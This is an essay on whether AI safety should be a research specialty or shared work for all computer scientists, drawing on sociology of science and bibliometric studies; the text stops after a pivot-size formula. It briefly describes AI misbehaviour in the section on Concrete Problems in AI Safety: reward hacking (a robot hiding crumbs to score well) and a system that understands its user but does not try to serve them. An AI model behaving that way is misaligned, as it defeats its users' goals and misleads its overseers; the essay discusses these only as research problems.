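# AI safety as a specialist research field or a shared task for all computer scientists

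## What the question is and why the answer depends on definitions

AI safety is research and engineering that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Specialists are researchers who make it their main and continuing work. Other computer scientists contribute to it now and then while mainly doing something else. Universities, companies and funders have to decide how much of the work to give to each group.

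Suppose a university can pay for ten posts. It can appoint ten safety specialists, or it can pay for a hundred computer scientists to spend a tenth of their time, roughly half a day a week, on safety. Both options provide the same number of hours. The ten specialists could work on one hard problem for years, even one that no product team needs solved. The hundred would bring some attention to safety to many more projects, and each of them already knows a system in detail. The university could also split the money.

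Which option is better depends partly on how researchers learn, change subject and earn credit, but first on what the university counts as safety work. A good share of the hundred may already be doing safety research if it includes checking whether an image classifier can correctly label a blurred photograph, but perhaps none of them are if it includes only work to prevent human extinction.

### Safety, alignment, ethics and capability research

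In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an example of an AI system going wrong. A household robot finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, so it cooks the cat. The robot is working properly and pursuing the goal its makers gave it, but they left out something obvious to any person.

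Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI safety also covers other problems, such as a robot's camera failing in dim light or a burglar taking control of the robot remotely. Andrew Critch, a researcher who in 2020 rated AI research areas by their value against extreme risks, also distinguishes what he calls AI existential safety, the prevention of harms at least as grave as human extinction. He warns against using "AI safety" as a synonym for it, since "safety" ordinarily covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligent machines.

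AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions, and it has its own venues and methods. A researcher in AI ethics might ask whether the household robot sends recordings of the family to its manufacturer, or whether it understands some accents worse than others. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Russell drafted an open letter in January 2015 calling on researchers to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. These aims overlap, since a robot that understands instructions better is both more useful and less likely to cause harm. Much of the dispute about who should do safety research depends on how large that overlap is.

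The answer also depends on whether AI safety is a topic, a research specialty or a discipline. A topic is a question that researchers can take up within their existing field, using its usual methods and journals. Members of a research specialty share problems, training, venues, jobs and standards of good work. Many people keep the word "discipline" for a specialty with its own university departments. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use it more loosely, for any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" with a common subject, and think that AI safety plainly qualifies. How many papers and conferences it has of its own is a separate empirical question. They care about the discipline's boundary because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's results and which of them politicians consult as experts.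 These effects grow stronger once journals and funding programmes form around it.

### Three positions on who should do the work

One view, which could be called the integration view, is that safety is part of competent AI engineering. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of lecture slides, Russell wrote that solving the control problem should be "an intrinsic part of the field", as containment is part of fusion research. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture he gave under the same title in Cambridge, England. A fusion reactor that cannot contain its plasma does not work, so nobody regards containment as an ethical extra. Russell was describing what AI research ought to become, since the slides end by calling for a fundamental change in how the field defines itself.

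Pushmeet Kohli, who led a robustness team at the AI company DeepMind, made the technical case in an interview published as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). In much of machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, a developer shows the system examples of inputs and the outputs it should give. The examples describe only part of the behaviour the developer wants, so the developer has to ask whether the system will also behave as intended on other inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this generalisation and have studied it since their field began, but it remains hard. For example, a network that labels photographs very accurately may label a school bus as an ostrich after a slight change to the image.

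Kohli therefore concluded that robustness and machine learning in general are the same problem, and that every practitioner should be thinking about it. He rejected the idea that safety is a tax on progress. He said a driver will probably complete a one-kilometre trip without wearing a seat belt, but on a drive around the planet, wearing one makes a real difference to who finishes. Wiblin repeated a comparison he had heard elsewhere, that bridge builders do not leave it to separate specialists to keep the bridge from falling down, and Kohli agreed. Wiblin and Harris add that Russell drew a radical conclusion from this reasoning, that researchers could perhaps stop using the term "AI safety research".

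Kohli held the integration view, but he ran a dedicated safety team, and DeepMind had a sister team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could in principle solve any problem. He thought the two teams' underlying problems were similar but granted that AGI raises some of its own. For example, a developer can describe what a narrow system should do in a narrow language, but nobody knows what language would work for a system without a fixed domain. Kohli's version of the integration view is therefore a claim about what every practitioner must attend to, and it does not make specialists unnecessary.

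On the specialist view, safety needs people with particular motives and knowledge. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Kohli in a later interview, excerpted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019). Christiano accepted that making systems do what people want and making them more capable are tightly linked, but he distinguished work that changes *when* things become possible from work that changes *how they turn out*. He argued that if everyone did 20 per cent more AI work of every sort, the same events would mostly happen sooner. The average piece of AI work therefore does roughly nothing to improve the long-run outcome, and a researcher who wants to improve it has to choose carefully what to work on.

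Christiano also argued that some failures will be fixed anyway, because an assistant that misunderstands its user is a poor product and its maker has every reason to fix it. He worried more about a system that understands what its user wants but is not trying to provide it. A product with that fault could still sell, so researchers who care mainly about the long term are more likely to look for it than equally skilled researchers who care mainly about working products. He saw some overlap, however, and thought that adversarial testing (a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail) and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system stays within set bounds) matter over both the short and the long term.

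Kohli and Christiano agree on much of the technical work, but they disagree about whether the effort to make useful products will reveal the worst failures in time. Kohli sounded optimistic. Christiano thought a good solution was more likely than not, but he put the chance of losing most of the value of humanity's future in the tens of per cent.

In Christiano's argument, a researcher's motive is separate from their job title. He said he would welcome a world with twice as many machine-learning researchers if half of them really cared about the long term, and would like it even better if that half worked directly on the long-term problem. He might prefer a hundred computer scientists who share that concern to ten specialists who don't.

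The argument from knowledge is strongest in areas that few people know. Critch guessed in 2020 that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent that makes decisions, came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If he was even roughly right, most computer scientists had no colleague nearby who could teach them the subject.

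The mixed view is that specialists and general researchers are both needed, for different tasks, and Critch's ratings help make it more specific. He scored each area out of ten for its helpfulness to existential safety and for its neglect. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1 for helpfulness, and its neglect fell from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, with a forecast of 1 for 2030. He reasoned that the industry already has incentives to work on robustness because companies cannot sell products that fail outside the laboratory. Accountability in machine learning got 8 for helpfulness, and its neglect fell only from 8 to 7, with a forecast of 5. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and they are now six years old. An employer could still use his reasoning to divide the work, leaving general researchers what their employers will pay for anyway and hiring specialists for the rest.

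"Specialist" can also refer to people from different fields, who may have read little of one another's work. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), by Francis Rhys Ward, describes two groups that both say they work on AI safety. Safety engineers set requirements for a system such as an autonomous vehicle and collect evidence that it meets them. A newer community studies machines that may become smarter than people, often using decision theory and game theory. Ward had worked with the engineers and was moving to research on how AI can learn human values. He thought that the engineers could gain from understanding the problems of AGI and that their methods might help to solve them. He also wanted philosophers and lawyers to help with bias and privacy.

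### Three conceptions of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three accounts of what belongs to AI safety. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from the development and use of AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

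They think that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that in practice the field often works from one of the narrower ideas. They cite as evidence introductory texts and mission statements that present the loss of human control, or of civilisation, as the reason the field exists.

Applied to five pieces of work, the conceptions give different results.

| Piece of work | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
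|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether face recognition errs more often on darker skin | Counts | Does not count | Counts if the researcher uses engineering methods |
| Testing a current model against hostile inputs | Counts | Counts only with an argument that the lessons carry over to future, more dangerous systems | Counts |
| Arguing philosophically that advanced AI agents would seek power | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
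| Proposing licences for models that need very large amounts of computing to train | Counts | Counts if the aim is to prevent catastrophe | Does not count |
| Explaining a refused loan so that the applicant can challenge it | Often does not count | Does not count | Often does not count |

The last row shows that even the widest conception excludes some work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work done for purposes other than reducing harm, such as giving people an explanation because they are owed one, or asking who may legitimately hold power over whom.

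A department that employed one person for each row would have four safety researchers under the Safety Conception, between one and three under the Catastrophic Conception, and one or two under the Engineering Conception. The choice of definition therefore affects the decision about the ten posts. Under the Safety Conception, the person who studies face recognition is already a specialist, although she may never have called her work "safety", and the department might spend its money on something it lacks. She might contribute occasionally under the Catastrophic Conception, but somebody would have to persuade her to change subject.

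The second row also matters because two researchers could run nearly identical experiments on a current model, and under the Catastrophic Conception only the one who added an argument about future systems would count as doing AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, since the people who add such an argument will mostly be those who already accept the catastrophic framing.

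They defend the Safety Conception using two tests. A good concept of AI safety should explain why its central projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm. On the first test, they argue that only the aim of preventing harm connects philosophical work on power-seeking with technical work on spotting inputs that a system was not built to handle. They also stress that different harms can have a common cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on, and a researcher who studies only one of these outputs may miss the shared cause. On the second test, they argue that a field will reduce harm more effectively if it judges projects on their merits than if it rules some out in advance.

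### Whether ethics and safety need separate teams

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from this that AI laboratories should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms to publish in the same venues, and they want those who study deception by AI systems to draw on existing work about misinformation. Critch's ratings lend them some unexpected support. He scored research areas for their value against extinction-level risk, and gave fairness in machine learning 6 out of 10 but preference learning, a standard alignment topic, only 1. On his view, a laboratory that assigned fairness to a separate "ethics" team would be keeping relevant work away from the people who worry about catastrophe.

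One worry is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in a merged field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it does more to reduce harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it does not, in which case putting it first was a mistake.

A stronger reply concerns how organisations judge merit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and compare it with communities that do the same under a restriction. The unrestricted community does better almost by definition. But a real laboratory has to estimate the harm prevented, and it can do this much better for some harms than for others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that technical work on existing systems is easier to carry out and to assess. In a merged team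 with one budget, a project that cuts abusive outputs by a measurable amount this quarter competes with a project whose value depends on how later systems behave. A manager who believes in both could still fund the first every time. Christiano's point about products supports this reply, because customers complain about abusive outputs and may never notice the problem the other project addresses. On this reply, reserved posts for catastrophic risk correct for a predictable bias.

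The reply is a good argument for reserving money and people, but a weaker one for having two teams. A laboratory could set aside posts for the gravest risks within a single group and keep the exchange of methods that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. Their point about common causes also holds, since both sorts of researcher often study the same model and training data.

### Whether a narrow definition turns people away

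The definition of AI safety may also affect how many people are willing to work on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, see three dangers in tying AI safety closely to existential risk. It may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. The public may come to think the field deals only with extinction. And people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures they could otherwise have supported. For example, an engineer who works on reliable medical software and finds talk of superintelligence far-fetched might conclude that AI safety has no place for her.

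To show how wide the field already is, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed its mainly peer-reviewed literature. They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates after removing papers that did not focus on AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with systems that fail on messy or unusual data (noise and outliers). Others covered the lack of ways to monitor a system, attacks by adversaries, and learning systems that try out dangerous actions.

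The review is good evidence that a large body of safety work has no particular connection with extinction, although the breadth comes partly from the search, because "robust" is a common word in machine learning. The claim that framing AI safety around extinction shuts people out remains a conjecture, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers and did not ask researchers why they had joined the field or stayed away. The people who wrote those 383 papers did the work regardless of what anyone else meant by AI safety. The framing could still deprive them of jobs, grants or a hearing from government, but counting publications cannot show whether it does.

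Someone worried about the worst risks can use the same figures to argue the opposite. The smallest of the eight groups was "undesirable behaviour", where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh placed the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Much of the total of 383 safety papers was work on noisy data that companies have their own reasons to do, so a dean who heard only the total might think the subject was well covered.

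This reply also has limits. The papers on agents whose goals conflict with human preferences are in a larger group, so the size of the smallest group understates how much work is relevant to catastrophe. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not want to diminish that discussion.

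Critch's terminology allows us to keep the wide definition without this drawback. He uses "AI safety" in its ordinary sense and gives the gravest risks a separate name, so that we can count the work on them separately. A university could then invite its hundred computer scientists to work on AI safety in the broad sense and still check, before it fills the ten posts, which of the gravest risks nobody on its staff is working on.

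## How far AI safety has become a field of its own

A university with ten AI safety posts to fill will find it much easier if the subject is already a research specialty, because it can choose from trained applicants and ask established specialists to judge them. If safety is only a topic that computer scientists take up now and then, the university has to persuade people to leave other subjects, and its appointments committee may not know what good work looks like. Sociologists of science have studied how some topics become specialties, and their work suggests what to look for in AI safety.

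### How a research specialty forms

Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, based a general four-stage model of how specialties develop on the history of one group in biology. In the 1940s this small group of scientists studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), they wanted to understand how infection by a single phage particle could release some 200 particles half an hour later, and what a gene is. Their work contributed to the origins of molecular biology. Harvey (2012) describes and criticises Mullins's model in *Social Research Glossary*.

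The model starts with two or more established scientists who come to see a problem in the same new way. Mullins called them a paradigm group, although they need not know one another. Each has other commitments, and none is training a group of students in the subject. In the network stage, they talk regularly in twos and threes, write papers together and recruit one another. Membership keeps changing, and few see themselves as part of a group. If the work goes well, they eventually agree on what to study and how, and set this out in a programme statement.

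A cluster forms when its members notice that they are a group, and outsiders often start to use a name for it. It normally has three or more researchers with doctorates, along with graduate students, at one or a few institutions. It is still fragile because it depends on personal contacts. It becomes a specialty once institutions regularly train people in the subject and recruit them into posts dedicated to it. By then the first students have succeeded in their own right, and the group has spread out and lost its community spirit, which Harvey describes as the penalty for success.

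In Mullins's account, most groups never get this far. Those that get there have a research programme, some early success, money, an organiser and a place to train students. The phage researchers had a summer course that Max Delbrück started at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1945. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy credits this course and its successors with giving generations of researchers practical experience.

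Harvey points out that Mullins supported his general claims with only a few unsystematic examples and did not analyse how money and other resources reach one group rather than another. The four stages are therefore a reasonable guide to what a specialty needs, but a poor basis for predicting that AI safety will become one.

Other sociologists, Ben-David and Collins (1966), looked at the wider setting in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, using psychology as their case. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) study movements, which they define as collective efforts to pursue a research programme that others in the field resist. They think a movement is more likely to appear when respected researchers are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to funding and jobs, and if its members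 have places, such as laboratories and conferences, where they can spend time with possible recruits. The members must also describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

Understanding Society's blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that Frickel and Gross offer generalisations about the conditions that help a movement, not a general theory, because they do not trace how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. Frickel himself said in an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), that single case studies reveal relatively little about the broader forces behind a movement, and he called for comparative research. He still held to the main idea that the winning ideas are those whose supporters organise most effectively,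 although many scientists believe that the best new ideas win.

Frickel thought his theory might be useful to academics who want to change the direction of their field, which is what MIRI was trying to do. A few years later, in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied eight young fields and movements, including bioethics, geriatrics and cryonics, for a philanthropic funder. According to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work.

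Some of the people who wanted AI safety to grow had studied how fields grow, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A new conference is good evidence of a specialty if researchers start it because they have outgrown the existing ones, but weaker evidence if a funder sets it up in the hope that a specialty will form around it.

### Five signs of a specialty

These accounts suggest testing AI safety for five things that members of a specialty share: problems, training, venues, jobs and standards. The problems correspond to Mullins's programme, and regular training and dedicated jobs distinguish what he calls a specialty from what he calls a cluster. Venues give members a place to meet recruits and judge one another's work. The standards come from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science whom Mullins followed. Kuhn thought that researchers in an established area solve puzzles under shared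 rules about which solutions and methods are acceptable.

AI safety acquired a list of problems early. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AGI as a threat to human existence. These two fit Mullins's description of a paradigm group. Russell's open letter of January 2015 then met the first of Frickel and Gross's conditions, since he was a respected insider who wanted his field to change direction. In 2016 six researchers, including Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which in Roytburg and Miller's account turned the philosophical worries into a technical agenda. It named five problems, and Russell's household robot can illustrate them:

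- **Negative side effects** are the damage a robot does on the way to its goal because nobody told it what to leave alone. Cooking the cat is an example.
- **Reward hacking** means scoring well without doing the job. A robot that earns its reward when the camera shows a clean floor might push the crumbs under the rug.
- **Scalable oversight** is the problem of supervising a robot that does far more in a day than the family has time to check.
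- **Safe exploration** means learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous, such as leaving the gas on to see what happens.
- **Robustness to distributional shift** means that the robot still behaves well in a house unlike the ones in its training data.

The list gave specialists a common programme, much like the programme statement that Mullins expected from a successful network. It also meets Frickel and Gross's condition that ideas be described in terms that matter to others, because a machine-learning researcher who thinks talk of extinction is far-fetched may still want to prevent reward hacking. But describing the problems this way also made them less distinctive and encouraged non-specialists to work on them. Robustness to distributional shift, for example, is a form of generalisation, which Kohli said every practitioner should be thinking about.

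AI safety has its own jobs. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) names the leading AI developers, government safety institutes and non-profit research groups as the organizations that now decide which risks get benchmarks. Some jobs at these organizations belong to the subject in Mullins's sense. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has an Alignment Science team, and in November 2024 the United States government launched an international network of AI safety institutes.

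There is less evidence on training. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers who said they worked on AI safety, AI ethics or a related subject. About two-thirds held a doctorate or were studying for one, and 71 per cent worked in universities. They averaged 4.4 years of experience in the area, roughly the length of one doctorate. If the wider field is similar, many of the people who could train the next students are fairly new themselves. This is only suggestive, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended one conference.

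That conference is a sign that the field is getting its own venues. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds it every year and publishes proceedings. Bo and colleagues chose it because, unlike the main ethics conferences, it attracts a substantial group of technical safety researchers. It covers both safety and ethics, although Roytburg and Miller observe that its call for papers still puts the two into separate tracks. They also list SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, among the venues specific to safety and ethics.

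AI safety has made the least progress towards its own standards. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that it needs them because most AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, whereas safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do and limit the worst case. A score of 99.9 per cent would please most AI researchers, but a safety researcher should examine the remaining 0.1 per cent because those failures could include a catastrophe.

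Navaie checked ten alignment papers to see whether their authors worked in this way. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None supported its central claim with an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. Navaie coded the papers alone. Because the sample is so small, he calculates that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent, which would still be low for a field whose purpose is to rule out disasters.

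Larger samples also suggest that safety researchers mostly use the standards of machine learning. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics (scores calculated by a computer), and about 1 per cent included studies of people. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. In Bo and colleagues' survey, those with a technical background tended to value research on human subjects less than others did. An appointments committee that wanted to judge a safety researcher by the specialty's own standards would find those standards still in dispute.

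### Growth at the main conferences

The best figures on the field's growth come from Silva and Oduro, who mainly wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing and three cover ethics.

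A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The ethics class covers harms to people and groups. The reliability class covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed systems, and the fourth class covers everything else. The model's instructions were to keep doubtful papers in the safety or ethics class, which gave 3,172 candidates for safety. A second model then checked these candidates more closely and removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers.

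| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of papers is the fairer measure, and it rose about 13-fold. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

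Silva and Oduro repeated the sorting on samples of papers with a model from a different family. After weighting to represent all the papers, the two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether to keep a paper as one about safety or ethics. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in, but Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the researchers read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed on this second question and agreed with the original label in 29 cases. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could not produce a 13-fold rise.

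The number of safety researchers may not have risen as fast. Silva and Oduro class attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on large language models as safety research. A researcher who spent 2020 looking for images that fool a classifier and 2025 looking for prompts that fool a chatbot would have moved from reliability to safety while doing much the same kind of work. Language models became far more common over these years, so some of the growth probably comes from such researchers. A count of papers cannot separate them from newcomers who chose safety as their subject.

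The definition also makes the field look smaller and younger than a broader one would. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety under a broader definition, Silva and Oduro's first pass classed only 27 per cent as safety, about 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning. A university that used the broader definition would find many more candidates for its ten posts, but a smaller share of them would have worked on misuse or loss of control.

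Silva and Oduro report that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at the seven general machine-learning and language conferences. This figure does not establish that safety has no venues of its own, because it depends heavily on which conferences they chose. Their ten include three for ethics and none for safety, so they could count a safety paper only if it appeared at a general or ethics conference. The general conferences also published 97.5 per cent of all papers at the ten conferences. Safety made up 3.1 per cent of the papers at the general conferences and 3.7 per cent at the ethics ones, so safety authors were not avoiding the ethics conferences.

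General conferences still seem to matter most. Roytburg and Miller's collection contains 2,119 safety papers from the general conferences but only 130 papers from SaTML, which may not all be about safety. Neither study covers IASEAI, and Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). For peer-reviewed conference papers, though, safety researchers seem to depend mainly on reviewers from machine learning as a whole. AI ethics has gone further in building separate venues, since about a third of its papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

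### How many authors stay with the subject

The number of AI safety papers could rise because a group of specialists is growing or because many computer scientists each write one. Roytburg and Miller give some evidence about which is happening. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

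Only 4,564 of these authors had two or more papers in the collection. The other 16,126, or 78 per cent, had one. Excluding authors who wrote only about ethics lowers that share slightly, to about 73 per cent of the 13,426 authors whose papers contained at least one safety keyword.

The figures do not prove that three-quarters of the people who publish on safety are occasional contributors. Many of them may be students starting a career in safety. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 59 per cent of the safety papers date from 2025, so many authors have had little time to write a second one. Roytburg and Miller also had no data from the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. These two meetings account for 43 per cent of all the papers accepted that year in Silva and Oduro's collection. Preprints are also missing, as is work published only on a company's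 website or an online forum.

A second safety paper does not make someone a specialist either. A professor with a large laboratory might put her name to forty papers in these years, two of them on safety. To tell specialists from occasional contributors, we would need to know what else each author published. Someone with a single safety paper may be a new specialist if they have published nothing else, but is an occasional contributor if they also have nine papers on image generation. Roytburg and Miller kept only papers on safety and ethics, so their data cannot distinguish the two groups.

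In the same data, 1,233 authors had two or more papers whose keywords all came from safety, and another 2,328 had papers whose keywords came from both fields. This suggests that roughly 1,200 to 3,600 people publish on safety repeatedly, depending on how many of the mixed authors we include. The range is not a count of full-time specialists, because the broad keywords bring in people who work on the robustness of ordinary systems, and the method misses anyone who advises a government or tests models inside a company without publishing at conferences. A proper count would require asking employers how many people they pay to work mainly on safety.

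### Whether the community is too closed

Roytburg and Miller mainly asked whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same community. They conclude that the two communities are deeply separated.

Part of this figure follows from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned each author to a camp based on the keywords in their papers. Two people who write a safety paper together both get its safety keywords, so the paper that connects them also makes them likely to end up in the same camp. The same method would probably show a high percentage for almost any two topics, such as vision and language. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels or connections, but this does not remove the problem.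 A comparison with another pair of subjects would show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart. Half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields, which suggests more overlap than the headline figure does, although a keyword is a weak sign of interest.

They also argue that contact between the two communities depends on a few people. They traced the shortest co-authorship chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the way co-authorship works, since a few prolific people connect everybody, and only a little from the divide between safety and ethics.

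Critics have made a broader charge that the community is insular. Silva and Oduro draw on *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It describes the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared beliefs about what matters and how to find things out. According to Silva and Oduro, a commitment to addressing long-term and catastrophic risk holds the group together, along with shared methods and overlapping funding sources. They add that it grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and literature.

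Bo and colleagues report a related criticism, that the field has close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions now) and the rationalist community. Critics say these ties have made safety researchers too alike in outlook and have shut other people out. If they are right, the field could lose useful recruits, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also fear, and specialists might overlook harms that people with a different outlook would notice. Silva and Oduro, citing Ahmed and colleagues, point out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

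One reply comes from Mullins, who held that researchers judge new work mainly by talking it over with colleagues who understand it. In his model, every specialty goes through a stage when a small group with its own culture does this. People who work on a problem that most of their field ignores have few other ways to find out whether their ideas are any good. If the first safety researchers had each taken a job in a different computer science department, many of them would have had nobody nearby to correct them.

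This is a good defence of the field's early years, but it is weaker now that the field produces more than a thousand conference papers a year. Mullins expected the closeness to fade as a specialty grew. He was also describing people who shared a scientific problem and a way of working, which an outsider could learn. A newcomer to the phage group, for example, could take Delbrück's summer course. Nobody can pick up a moral outlook that way, and a researcher should not need to share one to work on reward hacking. People who depend on the same funders may also hesitate to criticise one another's work.

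Christiano's argument about motives is still some reason to want a common outlook. A department could hire a few people who already worry about the worst failures but publish its research problems in ordinary technical language, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did, so that people who don't share the worry can work on them too.

Roytburg and Miller want conferences to hold joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings at which technical researchers and social scientists have to write papers together. They think that crossing from one community to the other is very difficult, both socially and professionally, and that this would make it easier, although co-authorship records cannot be used to measure that difficulty.

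## What it costs a researcher to change subject

A computer scientist who takes up AI safety has to spend time learning the subject, leaves behind some of the reputation she built in her old one, and may do worse work for a while. If these losses are small, a university can get useful research from a hundred computer scientists who each give safety half a day a week, but if they are large, most of that time will go on learning, and ten specialists are a better use of the money.

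Co-authorship records cannot measure this cost, but economists have used patents and citations to estimate it for science and invention as a whole.

### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. Knowledge can't be sold the way a machine can, because someone who buys a textbook still has to learn what is in it. As a field accumulates knowledge, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip because neither of them really knew how.

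Jones looked for these effects in United States patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch technological field between patents, which suggests that their expertise had narrowed. The age figure is the least reliable of the three, because Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample.

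He also found that inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and were more specialised, but made their first invention at about the same age as other inventors. He argues that few people will enter a field that demands many more years of study for the same income, so each person in a field with more to learn masters a smaller part of it.

AI safety is young, so its specialists have had little time to build up knowledge that a newcomer lacks. This makes it easier to enter than an older science, at least for people who already know machine learning. Anyone else may have to learn machine learning as well.

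How much a researcher has to learn matters a great deal to the university with ten posts. Suppose she needs a year of full-time study before she can contribute to a safety problem. Ten specialists would be ready after one year, but a hundred computer scientists studying half a day a week would need ten years. If two weeks of full-time study were enough, the hundred would be ready in 20 weeks.

### Measuring a change of subject

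Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move from their earlier work and how well the new work does. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals the same author had cited in the previous three years. They call the difference the pivot size:

pivot size = 1 − (new · past) ÷ (‖new‖ × ‖past‖)

"New" and "past" are lists of each journal's share of the citations. The product new · past is the sum, over all journals, of the two shares multiplied together. The length of a list, written ‖new‖ or ‖past‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the past work in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of those journals.

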